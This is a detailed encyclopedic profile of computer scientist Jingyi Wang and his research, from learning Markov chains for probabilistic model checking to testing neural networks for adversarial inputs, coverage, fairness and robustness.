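# Jingyi Wang: from formal verification to testing neural networks and language models

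## Doctoral work in Singapore on learning models for verification, 2013 to 2018

Jingyi Wang (王竟亦) is a computer scientist at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, where he leads the Intelligent System Security (IS2) Lab and works mostly on testing, verifying and repairing neural networks and large language models. He trained in Singapore in formal verification, in which researchers try to prove mathematically that a system has a stated property. After two research fellowships there, he moved to Hangzhou in 2020.

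The computer science bibliography DBLP lists him as *Jingyi Wang 0004*, alongside six numbered namesakes at Houston, British Columbia and several Chinese universities. One namesake, in the mathematics college at Shenzhen University, is easy to confuse with him because the verification researcher also gave a Shenzhen affiliation, in computer science, on some papers from his Singapore years.

Wang received a B.E. in information engineering from Xi'an Jiaotong University in July 2013 and a PhD from the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) in March 2018. His supervisor appears to have been Jun Sun, who taught at SUTD from 2010 to 2019 and co-authored every paper that DBLP lists for Wang up to 2018. Sun also co-founded PAT, a model-checking program, according to FM 2026's biography of him.

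### Verification, testing and the missing model

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and looking for failures. It can find faults but cannot prove that none remain, because it almost always leaves most inputs untried. Formal verification aims to provide that proof. In its most automatic form, model checking, an engineer writes a mathematical model of the system (its possible states and the moves between them) and a property such as "the tank never overflows". A program then examines every behaviour of the model and either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a behaviour that breaks it.

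Many systems can't guarantee that an event will never happen. A water plant that shuts itself down whenever a reading leaves its safe range will do so occasionally, and the operator wants to know how often. For such questions, probabilistic model checking uses a model of the system to compute how likely the system is to satisfy a property. The model is usually a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next.

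All of this requires a model. Writing one by hand is slow and error-prone, and for some systems nobody knows how to do it. This was still a problem after Wang's doctorate. Badings (2025), in a thesis on Markov models under uncertainty, starts from the same difficulty, that algorithms need precise probabilities which are not available for complex systems.

One way around it is statistical model checking, which runs the real system many times, counts how often the property holds and puts error bounds on the estimate. This needs no model, but each run is finite, so properties about what happens "eventually" or "always" are hard to check. The method also gives a number without explaining it, and someone has to restart the system over and over. The other way is to learn the Markov chain from recorded runs and then check the learned chain. Wang's doctoral papers are mainly about learning, including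 whether it is worth the effort.

### From recorded runs to a Markov chain

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) raised that doubt in the title of *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, which they presented at the FASE conference in 2017. Wang and Sun's co-authors were Qixia Yuan and Jun Pang of the University of Luxembourg.

They used an existing algorithm, AALERGIA, as the standard method. It takes a set of independent runs, each a string of observations, and arranges them in a tree. Each node represents a prefix of one or more runs and carries a count of the runs that start with it. A companion paper by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement*, gives a small example with 100 runs, where 0 stands for an acceptable state and 1 for a bad one. In the example, 88 runs are 0000, two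 are 0001, two are 001 and eight are 0011. The node 00 therefore has a count of 100, and its children 000 and 001 have counts of 90 and 10.

So far the tree only records what happened. It turns into a model when the algorithm merges nodes that probably stand for the same underlying state. Two nodes may merge if they end in the same observation and if their futures look alike, which means that for every possible continuation $\pi$

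$$|P_1(\pi) - P_2(\pi)| < \sqrt{\frac{6\epsilon \ln n_1}{n_1}} + \sqrt{\frac{6\epsilon \ln n_2}{n_2}}$$

Here $P_1(\pi)$ and $P_2(\pi)$ are the estimated probabilities of continuing with $\pi$ from each node, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the two counts, and $\epsilon$ is an adjustable setting. The right-hand side allows for chance variation and shrinks as the counts grow.

With $\epsilon = 1$, the lowest value for which the method's convergence guarantee holds, the algorithm merges two nodes whose next-step probabilities differ by 0.2 if each has 1,000 observations, because the allowance is then about 0.41. With 10,000 observations at each node, the allowance is about 0.15 and the algorithm keeps them separate. With only 100 at each, the allowance exceeds 1. Probabilities cannot differ by more than that, so any two nodes that end in the same observation pass the test, and a small sample therefore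 gives a very coarse model.

When the algorithm merges nodes, it adds their counts. Merging 000 into 00 in the example gives a count of 190, of which 12 lead to 001, so the chain moves to 001 with probability 12/190 (about 0.06) and otherwise stays where it is. The algorithm keeps merging until no compatible pair is left, then turns the counts into probabilities.

A larger $\epsilon$ means more merging and fewer states, so the choice matters a great deal. AALERGIA chooses $\epsilon$ using a score that is higher when the chain makes the recorded runs more likely and lower for each state the chain has. It searches for the best score with a method that only works if the score has a single peak. Wang and colleagues plotted the score against $\epsilon$ and found that on several systems it rose and fell repeatedly, so the search could easily miss the best value.

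Their alternative uses a genetic algorithm and needs no $\epsilon$. Each candidate is a list that assigns every tree node to a numbered state. Nodes with different last observations never share a state. The program scores each candidate by the same formula as before, favours the high scorers, swaps segments between pairs of them and reassigns nodes at random. It begins with one state per distinct observation and adds states one at a time until the score stops improving. The group implemented both methods in Ziqian, a toolkit of about 6,000 lines of Java, and used the probabilistic model checker PRISM to analyse the chains.

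They then gave each method the same amount of time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, on standard PRISM benchmarks and randomly generated chains for which the true probabilities were known. The genetic algorithm was more accurate than AALERGIA on most systems, but statistical model checking, which used no model, was "significantly more accurate" than either.

Learning did well when the true system had few states (for example, eight) but could be far off when it had many. On a leader-election protocol, the true probability jumps as the number of rounds increases. The learned chain smoothed out this jump, while statistical model checking got it right. On another protocol, the bad event was so rare that it appeared in no run, and the learned chains gave it probability zero, though random sampling doesn't help there either. Sometimes the answer also kept changing as more data came in, so a user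 couldn't tell when to stop.

For systems that can't be restarted at will, Wang and colleagues learned models from a single long log, using a variant that works out how much recent history it needs to predict the next observation. On random models of gene networks, the mean squared error was below four in a million. But in the largest networks, whose 1,024 states have an average probability of about 0.001 each, a typical error was still about a fifth of that average. On three sensors from a water treatment testbed, the learned chains gave the next reading an average probability of 0.97 or more. The readings change slowly, though, so a rule that simply repeated the last value would probably have scored well too.

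### Learning, abstraction and refinement

A learner that treats every distinct reading as a separate observation fails on decimal-valued sensors, because hardly any two readings match and so it has nothing to merge. Wang, Sun and Shengchao Qin developed a method called LAR to automate the decision about which differences matter. They posted the first version in 2016, and the journal version, written with Cyrille Jégourel, appeared in 2021.

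LAR checks properties of the form "the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most $r$". It starts with the crudest possible view of the system, which records only whether each state is bad. It learns a Markov chain from runs recorded this way and passes the chain to the model checker. If the property holds on the chain, LAR reports success and returns the chain as evidence.

If the property fails, the checker supplies a counterexample, here a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than $r$. The real system may not behave that way, and there is no true model to check against, so LAR samples new runs and applies a sequential hypothesis test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way (the experiments set the error rates at 5%). If the test confirms the counterexample, LAR reports a violation to the user. A rejected counterexample suggests that the view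 of the system's states was too crude, so LAR finds the transition whose learned probability most exceeds its observed frequency. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the real states that made this transition from those that did not. The classifier's dividing rule becomes a new yes-or-no fact to record about every state, and the loop starts again.

Their running example is Crowds, a protocol that hides the sender of a message by passing it among users at random. The property limits the chance that an eavesdropper observes the true sender more than once. With states labelled only "bad" or "not bad", the learned chain has two states and a 0.002 chance per step of moving to the bad one. Such a chain is certain to reach the bad state eventually, so the property fails however safe the protocol is. LAR then finds the rule `new < runCount`, which separates the last round of the protocol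 from the earlier ones. This adds a state in which the protocol ends, and the property passes.

The group tested LAR on 13 configurations of four systems, including a simulator of the water plant. LAR verified the property every time, while AALERGIA and the genetic algorithm failed on about half the systems even with some manual help. For the largest Crowds configuration, which has about two million states, LAR needed a chain of six states and estimated the probability at 0.0877. The true value was 0.0861.

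This is good evidence that LAR finds the right level of detail, but weaker evidence about verification. The group set every threshold at least 20% above the true probability, so every property was true and LAR's perfect record could not show whether it ever passes a false one. Some of the learned chains greatly underestimated the true probability, which can make a false property appear true. For one configuration of a fault-tolerant circuit, the true value was 0.2695 and the chain gave 0.1458. With a threshold of 0.2, that chain would satisfy a property that the circuit violates, although the hypothesis test might have caught the violation in an earlier round. LAR's guarantee for a "verified" answer holds only with an unlimited supply of runs. Despite the 2017 finding, Wang and colleagues compared LAR with other learners and left a systematic comparison with statistical model checking to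 future work.

### "Verifying" a water treatment plant

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2017) applied model learning to real data in *Towards 'Verifying' a Water Treatment System*. SWaT is a scaled-down but working treatment plant at SUTD with six stages, 25 sensors and 26 actuators such as pumps and valves. Experts from Singapore's Public Utility Board had spent months trying to model it by hand and given up. Restarting the plant is expensive, which rules out statistical model checking and the original form of LAR, since LAR needs many separate runs.

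The group adapted the method to two long logs. They took seven days of normal operation, learned from the first four and kept the other three for testing. They used the learned chain's steady-state distribution, the fraction of time it spends in each state in the long run, to estimate how often each sensor's reading lies above or below its operating range. They set the permitted share of time 20% above the share in the training log.

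They evaluated 47 properties. For 19 of them, the training log contained no violations, so they had nothing to learn from and counted the system as safe on that evidence. Of the remaining 28, they reported 24 as verified and four as violated. Most of the chains had fewer than 100 states, small enough for an engineer to inspect or to build into a runtime monitor. For several flow sensors, the rate of out-of-range readings was about 1% in the training log but zero in both the learned chain and the test log.

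The 24 successes are weaker evidence than the word "verified" suggests. The thresholds come from the same log as the chains, so a chain that merely reproduces its training data will pass. The procedure consults the test log only when a chain fails its property, so it never checks a pass against that log. A check would have mattered in at least two cases. A conductivity sensor was above its limit 60% of the time in the training log, which made the permitted share 73%. The chain gave 65% and passed, but in the test log the sensor was above its limit the whole time. A chemical sensor in the same stage also passed, with a permitted share of 92%, but was above its limit throughout the test log. Wang and colleagues suspected that the four reported violations arose because the plant had not settled into steady behaviour within seven days, and that explanation would fit these two sensors just as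 well.

Wang and colleagues put "verifying" in quotation marks in both titles, which acknowledges most of this from the start. A proof about a model applies to the system only if the model covers what the system does, and a chain learned from four days of data is not guaranteed to do so. They wrote that without a system model "precisely verifying the system is impossible". They offer a conditional claim, that the property holds if the chain is right, and they provide the chain so that others can check it for mistakes.

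### Optimal concolic testing

*Towards optimal concolic testing* (Xinyu Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Jingyi Wang's doctoral work, used Markov chains to decide how to test a program. It received an ACM SIGSOFT Distinguished Paper Award at ICSE 2018, a major software engineering conference. Xinyu Wang of Zhejiang University is the first author, and Jingyi Wang is the fifth of six.

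Concolic testing mixes *conc*rete and symb*olic* execution. Concrete execution here means running the program on random inputs, which takes little compute but can miss narrow branches. If some code runs only when two 32-bit integers are equal, random testing needs about four billion tries on average to reach it. Symbolic execution collects the conditions along a path through the program and uses a constraint solver to find an input that satisfies them. The solver handles "x equals y" at once, but a condition such as "the square of x ends in 9" can be hard for it, while random inputs meet that condition about one time in five. A good tester would switch between the two methods, and existing tools did so by rules of thumb.

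Xinyu Wang and colleagues defined the optimal strategy for switching between random testing and path solving. They modeled the program as a Markov chain whose states are locations in the code. From this they built a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with choices and costs. Its states record which locations the tests have covered so far, and at each state the strategy chooses either a random test or a particular path to solve. The optimal strategy has the lowest expected cost of covering every reachable location.

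Suppose a program has two equally likely branches, a random test costs 1 and solving for either branch costs 2. The first random test covers one branch and the other takes two more tests on average, so random testing costs 3 in expectation, while solving for both branches costs 4. (The paper puts random testing at 2, which seems to leave out the first test, but random testing is cheaper than solving for both either way.)

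A model checker can compute the optimal strategy, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of code locations, so the group could do this only for random chains of 5 to 20 states. On chains with 10 or more states, every existing strategy they tried needed at least 11 times the effort of the optimal one. They also proposed a greedy method that estimates branch probabilities from the tests so far and picks the option with the highest expected new coverage per unit of effort. It needed two to five times the optimal effort, although on the five-state chains the default strategy of KLEE, a widely used symbolic execution tool, did slightly better (1.7 times against 2.1).

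For tests on real code, they used 20 functions from the GNU Scientific Library, a collection of numerical routines in C. After five minutes, the greedy method had covered 72.6% of the instructions on average, while none of KLEE's four strategies had reached 30%. After 30 minutes, the greedy method had covered 76.9% and KLEE's best strategy had covered 36.5%.

Plain random testing accounts for most of the large gap over KLEE. It covered 65.5% after five minutes and 74.0% after 30, so the greedy method's switching had added about three percentage points by then. The choice of functions probably also hurt KLEE, since the group picked those with the lowest coverage in an earlier study that had used KLEE. The definition of "optimal" has proved more durable than the numbers. Wang and Sun returned to the problem with Shunkai Zhu and others in a 2025 paper on optimal symbolic execution, listed in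 DBLP. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), including Zhenbang Chen from the 2018 team, again treat concolic testing as a Markov decision process, this time to decide which inputs are worth handling symbolically.

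## The turn to neural networks, 2018 to 2020

After his PhD, Wang was a research fellow with Jun Sun at SUTD from April 2018 to April 2019, then with Dong Jin Song at the National University of Singapore until June 2020. Dong co-founded PAT with Sun and others, and his university page lists both formal methods and trusted machine learning as research areas. He co-authored three of the four main neural network papers Wang worked on in these two years.

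Wang also regularly co-authored papers with researchers at Zhejiang University well before he moved there. The IS2 Lab's *Publications* page lists Xinyu Wang and Peixin Zhang as his co-authors on the 2018 concolic testing paper, and lists them again, with Guoliang Dong, on the next ICSE paper in 2019.

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into a label by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Training sets the strengths (weights) of the connections between neurons. Nobody writes the rules the network follows, so an engineer has no program logic to read and usually no precise statement of what the network should do. Methods for formally verifying networks existed by 2018, but they required a lot of computation and worked only for some kinds of network.

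### Detecting adversarial examples with altered networks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network mislabels it. For instance, a person still sees a cat in the altered picture, but the network labels it a dog. Wang's papers use the term more broadly, for any input that the network mislabels, including unaltered ones.

Wang's first paper on the problem was *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, May 2018). They added small random changes to an image and counted how often the network's label for it changed. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the smallest changes altered the label of a normal image 0.13% of the time. For adversarial images, the rate was between 4.9% and 10.4%, depending on the attack.

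In their ICSE 2019 paper, *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) altered the network rather than the input. They borrowed the idea from mutation testing, in which engineers plant small faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. The operator that worked best on adversarial inputs picks a few neurons at random and flips the sign of their weights. The MNIST network has 236 neurons, so a mutation rate of 0.05 changes 12 of them. The group discarded any mutated network that kept less than 90% of the original's accuracy.

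For an input $x$, a network $f$ and a set $F$ of altered copies $f_i$, the label change rate is the share of copies that disagree with the original:

$$\varsigma(x) = \frac{|\{f_i \in F : f_i(x) \neq f(x)\}|}{|F|}$$

Wang and colleagues measured it with 500 copies of each network. Besides the ordinary mistakes, they used five published attacks. One of these, the "black-box" attack, needs no access to the network's internals. CIFAR10 is a standard set of small colour photographs.

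| Inputs | MNIST, mutation rate 0.05 | CIFAR10, mutation rate 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.88% | 5.05% |
| Ordinary mistakes | 32.53% | 32.18% |
| FGSM attack | 54.54% | 27.87% |
| JSMA attack | 59.07% | 47.75% |
| C&W attack | 27.73% | 33.95% |
| Black-box attack | 53.97% | 21.66% |
| DeepFool attack | 50.30% | 47.70% |

Running 500 copies on every input would be wasteful, so the detector runs them one at a time and decides when to stop with a sequential hypothesis test from statistical model checking, the kind that LAR applied to counterexamples. Where LAR sampled runs of a system, the detector samples altered networks. After $n$ copies, of which $z$ changed the label, it computes

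$$\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{z}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-z}$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ lie 10% above and 10% below a threshold. In the most sensitive setting, this threshold is the upper end of the confidence interval for the average normal rate (4.41% for MNIST). With error rates of 5%, the detector classifies an input as adversarial when the ratio falls to 1/19 and as normal when it reaches 19.

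With these MNIST settings, each label change multiplies the ratio by about 0.82, and each unchanged label multiplies it by about 1.009. Fifteen changes in a row are enough to raise an alarm, but an input whose label never changes needs 320 copies before the detector can classify it as normal. Wang and colleagues found that normal inputs usually needed more copies than adversarial ones. They reported that checking one input took under 0.1 seconds when the copies were made in advance.

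The detector caught 96.4% of adversarial inputs on MNIST, using an average of 74.1 copies, and 90.6% on CIFAR10, using an average of 86.1. These averages exclude normal inputs, which would be most of the inputs in practice.

False alarms are a bigger problem. The same settings correctly passed 89.7% of normal inputs on MNIST but only 74% on CIFAR10. If one CIFAR10 input in a hundred were adversarial, a thousand inputs would produce about nine true alarms and 257 false ones. A higher threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more attacks. The 5% error rates don't prevent these false alarms, because they apply only to whether an input's label change rate is above the threshold. Some normal inputs have a high rate, so the test flags them even when it judges the rate correctly.

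Wang and colleagues explained the difference in rates by assuming that most adversarial examples land just across the decision boundary, the dividing line in the space of inputs where the network's label changes. Their reasoning was that attacks are designed to alter an input as little as possible, so a small shift of the boundary should often put the examples back on the other side. The MNIST results fit this explanation only loosely, because FGSM isn't designed to find the smallest change, yet its examples changed label about twice as often as those of C&W, which is.

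Because of this assumption, an attacker who knew about the detector might evade it by making a somewhat larger change that pushes the input further past the boundary, where altered copies would be more likely to agree with the original. The paper's experiments use standard attacks, none of them designed to evade this detector. Wang and colleagues cited an evaluation by Athalye and others that had found most of the recent defences ineffective, so the detection rates are best read as results against attackers who don't know about the detector.

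### Learning an automaton from a recurrent network

In his doctoral work, Wang had learned Markov chains from the logs of a water plant. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) applied a similar approach to the internal states of a neural network. Guoliang Dong is the first author and Wang is a corresponding author. The paper appeared at the ASE conference in 2020.

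A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as a sentence, one item at a time. After each item it updates its hidden state (512 numbers in these experiments), which carries information about what it has read so far. The final label depends only on the last hidden state.

Hardly any two hidden states are equal, as with decimal-valued sensor readings, so Dong and colleagues grouped them. They ran the training texts through the network, collected the hidden states and sorted them into a few clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm. Each text then becomes a short string of cluster numbers ending in a label. AALERGIA, the algorithm from the 2016 study, learns a probabilistic automaton from these strings, which is much like a Markov chain but has a symbol on each move. The program starts with two clusters and adds one at a time until the automaton's output matches the network's as often as the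 user has asked, or until time runs out.

One of their examples is a film review that has nine words left after common words are removed: "film rival live fine little amuse-bouche keep appetite whetted". With two clusters, the hidden states after the first three words fall into cluster 1, and those from "fine" onwards fall into cluster 0. The automaton follows this string to a state from which a model checker computes a probability of 0.8463 for "positive" and 0.1537 for "negative".

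This automaton has five states: a start state, one for each cluster and one for each label. Its prediction therefore depends only on the cluster of the last hidden state, and every review that ends in cluster 0 gets the same value, 0.8463. The network also computes its label from the last hidden state, so some agreement between the automaton and the network is unsurprising. The automaton takes hidden states as input, not words, so the user has to run the network first. Dong and colleagues say they meant the automaton to help interpret the network, not to replace it.

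They tested the method on 20 networks, two for each of ten datasets. Eight of the datasets were artificial languages, such as strings with balanced parentheses, and two were collections of film reviews, RTMR and IMDB. They mainly measured fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the automaton and the network give the same label. Average fidelity was 89% on RTMR and 96% on IMDB, compared with 64% and 62% for an earlier method that also clusters hidden states but keeps only the most frequent move from each cluster. Another earlier method, which learns an exact automaton by querying the network, scored about three percentage points higher on the artificial languages but ran out of time on the reviews, where every word in the vocabulary counts as a separate symbol.

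The automata are sometimes too large to read. With ten clusters, the automaton for RTMR had 48 states and the one for IMDB had 1,505, even though the group had kept only IMDB reviews of at most 50 words. Adding clusters sometimes lowered fidelity on IMDB, and Dong and colleagues suspected that the learning algorithm had failed to settle on a concise model.

They also used the automata to detect adversarial texts, reasoning that if a text is altered just enough to change its label, the automaton should give similar probabilities to the new label and the others. The score is the probability of the network's label divided by the probability of the others, and a low score suggests an adversarial text. With eight to ten clusters, an adversarial text scored lower than a normal one about 85% of the time on RTMR and 92% to 93% on IMDB. With two clusters, the figure for RTMR was only 57% or 68%, depending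 on the type of network. All the adversarial texts came from one tool, TextBugger, so it is hard to say how well the method would work on texts from other tools.

### Does test coverage track robustness?

Software engineers often judge a set of tests by its code coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests run. Researchers had adapted this idea to neural networks, first with neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. They hoped that a network tested to high coverage and retrained on the tests would be robust, meaning that it keeps its correct output when an input changes slightly.

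In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) checked whether this holds. Yizhen Dong of Tianjin University and Peixin Zhang are joint first authors. The group trained 25 networks of different designs, 14 on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR10. They attacked each with three methods and retrained it separately on each set of adversarial examples, which gave 75 more networks. They then computed 25 measures, including eight of coverage, using more than 6,100 hours of GPU time in total.

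They used two measures of robustness. The CLEVER score estimates how far an input must move before the network can get it wrong, so a higher score is better. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input.

The group compared the measures using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Neuron coverage had a correlation of between −0.16 and −0.29 with the CLEVER score and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. A correlation of −0.29 means that the two measures ranked about 65% of pairs in opposite orders. The only positive correlation between coverage and robustness was weak and occurred for one coverage measure on CIFAR10.

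Retraining produced similar results. The gain in coverage from adding adversarial examples to the tests was not positively correlated with the gain in robustness, and for one coverage measure on CIFAR10 the correlation was negative. Robustness on CIFAR10 did tend to improve more when the retrained network kept more of the original network's correct behaviour.

The data support a narrower claim than Dong and colleagues' conclusion that improving coverage does not help to improve robustness. In the first comparison, every network for a dataset faced the same test images, so the differences in coverage came from the networks and not the tests. An engineer who uses coverage, by contrast, has one network and wants to know which tests to add. The retraining comparison is closer to this, but its new tests came from attacks and not from a search for higher coverage. It also included only 42 networks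 on MNIST and 33 on CIFAR10. Some correlations also changed sign between families of networks.

Even so, researchers who proposed coverage measures had mostly assumed the link to robustness or checked it on a few networks, and Dong and colleagues did not find it in a much larger study. They offered two tentative explanations. One was that a handful of inputs can already activate most neurons, so high coverage is not very informative. The other was that fixing a bug in ordinary software removes that bug, while retraining in effect produces a new network, with no guarantee that it is better. They left open how testing could make a network more robust, a question Wang took up in 2021 with a method called RobOT.

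### Testing for individual discrimination

The last of the four papers, on fairness testing, is *White-box Fairness Testing through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020). It won an ACM SIGSOFT Distinguished Paper Award at ICSE 2020, Wang's second in three years, and SIGSOFT later chose the paper as a Research Highlight. Peixin Zhang is the first author, and Wang's other co-authors include Sun, Dong Jin Song and Ting Dai of Huawei.

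The user first names the protected attributes, such as gender, race or age. A record $x$ is then discriminatory for a network $D$ if some other possible record $x'$

- differs from $x$ in at least one protected attribute,
- matches $x$ in every other attribute, and
- gets a different label, so that $D(x) \neq D(x')$.

This gives the tester a test oracle, a rule for deciding whether an output counts as a failure. The tester doesn't need to know the correct label for either record, because two different labels are enough to show the fault. But the rule covers only direct use of a protected attribute. A network that never receives gender as an input passes automatically, even if it infers gender from the other columns and gives women worse results.

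Finding such pairs at random is slow. Zhang and colleagues used the gradient, which shows how a network's output responds to a small change in each part of the input and is also what many attacks rely on. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, the journal version, work through an example with US census data. The network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and each record is a list of 13 numbers:

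`[4, 0, 6, 6, 0, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 40, 100]`

The ninth number is gender, with 1 for male. Changing it to 0 leaves the prediction the same, so the record is not discriminatory. The search then computes the gradient for both the male and the female version. Where the two gradients have the same sign, it moves that attribute one unit in the direction they indicate, in both versions at once. Zhang and colleagues expected this to widen the gap between the two outputs, so that one version would cross the decision boundary before the other. After one step, with any out-of-range value moved back to the nearest allowed one, the record is

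`[4, 1, 6, 6, 0, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 41, 39]`

and now the network gives the man and the woman different predictions. This first phase, called global generation, starts from records across the dataset and takes up to ten steps from each.

The second phase searches for more discriminatory cases near each one already found. It now favours the attributes with the smallest gradients, because changing them should leave the two different predictions unchanged. In the example, it picks working hours, which had a 61% chance of selection, and lowers them from 41 to 40, producing another discriminatory record.

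On three tabular datasets (census income, German credit and Portuguese bank marketing), the method found about 25 times as many discriminatory records as AEQUITAS, an earlier tool that relies more on random search. That figure is the average of six ratios ranging from 6 to 43. For gender in the census data, the method found 47,644 records and AEQUITAS found 2,930. The group also compared the method with one that uses symbolic execution, which they had to reimplement because its code was not public. In 500 seconds, the gradient search found 6.5 times as many cases, but the share of generated records that were discriminatory was almost the same (42.8% against 41.5%), so its advantage was mostly speed.

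The totals are larger than the number of separate problems the method finds. In the census test for gender, the first phase found 334 discriminatory records, and the second made a thousand attempts to find more around each one, so most of the 47,644 records are close variants. They are still useful as training data. In the journal version, retraining on generated cases reduced discrimination by 57.2% on average for the tabular datasets.

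Some of the generated people are also odd. In the dataset's column order, the single step in the example changed the person's type of employer, occupation, family relationship, weekly hours and native country. One more hour of work is a small change, but occupation codes are arbitrary, so moving from code 1 to code 2 could mean a completely different job. The country went from "missing" to a specific one only because 39 was the highest valid code. The relationship column includes "husband" and "wife", so changing gender alone can also produce a female husband, even when every value is within its range.

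The method needs access to the network's gradients, so an outsider who can only submit records and read the predictions can't use it. The journal version extends it to text, testing networks that label online comments as toxic or not. The search replaces words with similar ones, and it produced 2.68 times as many discriminatory texts as random replacement did. Similar words don't always preserve the meaning, though. In the paper's example, "Gypsies" replaces "Jews", which changes whom the comment is about. Zhang and Zhang's later tool, EIDIG, presented in *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search*, kept the division into a global and a local phase.

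## The laboratory at Zhejiang University, 2020 to 2026

Wang probably started at Zhejiang in the summer of 2020, soon after his research fellowship in Singapore ended. His own pages give no start date, but his profile for ASE 2020, a conference held that September, lists Zhejiang as his affiliation above a biography that still describes him as a research fellow in Singapore.

Wang is a tenure-track assistant professor in the College of Control Science and Engineering. His official page (Wang, 2025) also lists the titles "100 Young Professor" and "Doctoral supervisor". The first comes from the university's Hundred Talents Program (百人计划), which recruits early-career researchers to tenure-track posts, so it does not mean he is a full professor. He is still listed as an assistant professor in IS2 Lab's *Group Members*, which includes students who left in 2026, and in FSE 2027's *Jingyi Wang*,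 a profile for a conference in July 2027.

The IS2 Lab divides its research into two tracks. "Software Engineering for Trustworthy AI" covers the testing, verification and repair of AI models. "AI-Empowered Formal Analysis of System or Software Security" covers the software that industrial systems depend on, such as operating-system kernels, security protocols and control programs. The lab's funders are the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the China Computer Federation (CCF), Huawei, Alibaba and Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay. The lab shares two of its three postdocs, Jialuo Chen and Hao Bu, with Ant, and the third, Xicong Shen, with Alibaba. It also has nine PhD students and an exchange student from Hangzhou Dianzi University, Jianan Ma, who is first author on the main repair papers.

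IS2 Lab's publication list shows who has worked with Wang most often since the move, and what they worked on. RobOT, DeepJudge and VeRe are tools described below.

| Collaborator | Main joint work since 2020 |
|---|---|
| Jun Sun (Singapore Management University) | RobOT, symbolic execution, industrial controllers, security protocols |
| Peng Cheng (Zhejiang) | RobOT, DeepJudge, fuzzing, industrial controllers |
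| Youcheng Sun (Belfast, then Manchester) | RobOT, DeepJudge, VeRe, debugging of neural networks |
| Xingjun Ma (Deakin, at the time of RobOT and DeepJudge) | RobOT, DeepJudge, checking that a jointly trained model has "forgotten" one participant's data |
| Wenhai Wang | Operating-system verification, backdoors planted when a model is compressed, language-model safety |
| Dongxia Wang (Zhejiang) | RobOT, fairness of recommender systems, language-model safety |

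The paper on forgetting, VeriFi, was runner-up for the 2024 best paper award of the journal *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*.

### RobOT: which tests are worth retraining on?

In *RobOT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) addressed the question the coverage study had left open. Retraining may not improve a network the way patching a bug improves a program, so they judged a test's value by what the network learns from it.

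They took their measure of value from robust training, an existing technique that trains a network on the worst example it can find near each training input. "Worst" means having the highest loss, the number that training tries to reduce and that grows as the output gets further from the correct answer. Loss alone is a poor way to compare tests, because some inputs have a high loss wherever one looks around them. Wang and colleagues instead estimated how much further the loss could rise. For a test $x^t$ made from an original input $x_0$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $x^t$ and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed, the measure is

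$$c(x^t) = \max_{\|x - x_0\| \le \epsilon} \langle x - x^t,\, g \rangle$$

They called it first-order loss. A value of zero means that, judging by the gradient, no other allowed change would raise the loss further.

For ordinary straight-line distance, the paper simplifies this to $\epsilon\|g\|_2$, which in effect measures how steep the loss is at the test. The exact value is $\epsilon\|g\|_2 - \langle x^t - x_0, g\rangle$, so the simplification is correct only when $x^t$ is still at $x_0$. A test at the edge of the allowed region in the steepest direction is a strong test and should have a value of zero. The exact formula gives zero, but the simplified one gives a large value.

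RobOT's main strategy for choosing retraining tests is to rank them by first-order loss and take half from each end. A second strategy samples evenly across the range. RobOT also has a fuzzer, a program that makes tests by repeatedly altering inputs. It alters an image slightly to lower the network's confidence in the original label and raise the first-order loss. If the loss reaches a new high or falls below a tiny threshold, the fuzzer keeps working from that image, and it saves the image as a test if the label has also changed. RobOT then retrains the network on the original data plus the new tests and repeats the process until the network is as robust as the user requires.

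Robustness here means accuracy on adversarial examples from two standard attacks, FGSM and PGD. The group used four sets of small images and two modest networks, LeNet-5 and ResNet-20. In 20 minutes, RobOT's fuzzer generated an average of 13,667 tests, compared with 17,864 for ADAPT, a tool guided by neuron coverage. Retraining on RobOT's tests still improved robustness more, by 51.1% compared with 34.2% for ADAPT's. The gap was widest on Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing pictures (69.0% against 27.2%), and much smaller on CIFAR10 (27.4% against 20.5%). In a separate experiment on choosing among existing tests, retraining lowered accuracy on normal images by at most 1.7 percentage points.

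These gains may not carry over to other attacks. FGSM and PGD both follow the gradient of the loss, as RobOT's fuzzer partly does, so these attacks could favour RobOT over ADAPT. The paper also seems to use one fixed set of attack images for each dataset. If so, the score measures how well a retrained network handles old attacks, and new attacks on that network might succeed more often. When Wang and colleagues ran tests from three coverage-guided tools on networks retrained on attack images, average accuracy on CIFAR10 was only 14% to 19%. They did not compare RobOT with robust training, the technique it came from, so it is unclear whether choosing tests this way adds anything.

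### DeepJudge: is this network a copy?

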